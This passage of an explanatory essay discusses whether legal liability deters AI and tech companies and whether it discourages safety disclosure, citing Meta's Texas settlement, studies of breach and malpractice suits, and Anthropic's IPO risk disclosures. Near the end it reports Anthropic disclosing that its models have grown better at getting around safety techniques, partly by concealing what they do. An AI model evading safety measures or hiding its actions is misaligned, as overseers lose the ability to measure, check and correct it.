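Meta is paying Texas an average of $280 million a year for five years, about 0.2 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue. Clearview's canceled settlement would have given the class about 23 percent of the company.

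These shares show that the largest companies can afford such settlements, but not that the settlements fail to deter, because the deterrence formula does not include a firm's total revenue. If asking Texans for consent would have cost Meta $50 million, as in the earlier invented example, then the $1.4 billion settlement was 28 times the cost of obeying the law. A company that expected to pay that much would have asked for consent, however rich it was. The low chance of being sued before 2022 explains Meta's conduct better than its wealth does.

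The size of a cost relative to revenue may still matter in practice, because executives have limited time and can easily leave a cost of 0.2 percent of revenue a year to the legal department. They cannot do the same with a court order to halt a product or delete a model, which may be why Meta's settlement with Texas protects its models.

### What researchers have measured

The best way to study deterrence would be to compare similar companies, some exposed to a law and some not. Researchers have made similar comparisons in other fields, but the studies described here do not cover AI developers.

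Sasha Romanosky, David Hoffman and Alessandro Acquisti examined more than 230 federal lawsuits over data breaches between 2000 and 2010. They also compared the breaches that led to suits with those that did not. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Defendants settled about 30 percent more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or a court had certified a class.

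The result bears on Calfee and Craswell's model, because lawyers did seem to respond to harm and to the company's conduct. But that conduct was offering credit monitoring after a breach, which is different from protecting the data. The companies that offered it may also have differed in other ways. Most of these suits were also not based on a fixed sum per person. Under the Illinois biometric act, plaintiffs can sue without showing a loss, so the link between harm and suits is probably weaker there.

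Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a cleaner comparison in American military hospitals. Active-duty patients cannot sue for careless treatment there, but their family members can, and so can any patient at a civilian hospital. When a military hospital closes, active-duty patients who move to civilian hospitals gain the right to sue, and the change is unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

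The threat of malpractice suits changed how doctors behaved, but the extra care had no visible benefit for patients. Meta's removal of its face filters looks similar. The comparison has limits, since a malpractice suit depends on whether the doctor was careless, whereas a biometric suit can depend on a missing form. Doctors can also recognize most of the situations that lead to suits, while a developer may not know how a new model will fail.

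### Does liability reward silence about safety?

A suit for deception needs a statement or a misleading silence, so companies that say more about their products give plaintiffs more to cite. Florida uses OpenAI's published promise of extensive testing against it. Customers sued ConverseNow partly over disclosures in its own privacy policy. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Florida has already used such statements against OpenAI, citing its leaders' support for a slowdown.

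Internal research creates the same problem, because a study that finds a risk proves the company knew of it. The clearest example comes from social media. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees alleged that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality, after Haugen's leak had shown how damaging such research could be. Meta denied suppressing it. If the employees are right, Meta learned less about its own product because it feared exposure.

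However, a plaintiff can also use discovery to force a company to hand over relevant records. In November 2025 a court filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms revealed a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts say Meta ended the project and did not publish the result, while Meta says the study's method was flawed. Without the suit, the public would probably not have learned about the study. New Mexico's case against Musk may bring out similar records about Grok, because the state alleges that the company ignored warnings from its own staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

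Discovery often ends before it reveals much. Meta, for instance, settled with Texas before the state could question Mark Zuckerberg. A defendant with something to hide has an extra reason to settle early. Companies also ask judges to keep documents confidential.

The argument about silence is stronger for some statements than for others. If OpenAI stops advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers because it cannot prove the claim, parents lose nothing of value. But the public would lose something valuable if companies stopped publishing testing plans or frank warnings about what their models can do. Deception law mostly threatens the advertisement, since a company that openly describes a danger has not misled anyone about it. But the same warning can help a plaintiff prove knowledge in a negligence or hacking case.

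Some evidence suggests that disclosing errors reduces legal claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. A study of the program found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state too, so the program may not explain the whole decline. And a hospital usually deals with one injured patient at a time, whereas an AI company that admits a flaw may be admitting it to millions of users, each with a claim.

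Some laws leave companies no choice about disclosure. Romanosky, Acquisti and Rahul Telang found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. Securities law also requires disclosure from companies that sell shares. Anthropic had to weigh the risk that its warnings would help plaintiffs against the risk that investors would sue if it left them out. According to Nolan, it disclosed, among much else, that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing what they are doing, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

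A prospectus is written for investors, though, and describes harm to other people mainly as a cost to the company. Chakravorti, a business scholar at Tufts University, proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm to everyone else, such as workers who lose skills by relying on AI. Under present law, a company that published one voluntarily would be creating evidence that plaintiffs could use against it. American courts already have a rule for a similar problem. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been careless, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule does not cover published risk assessments, but a legislature could extend the same protection to them.
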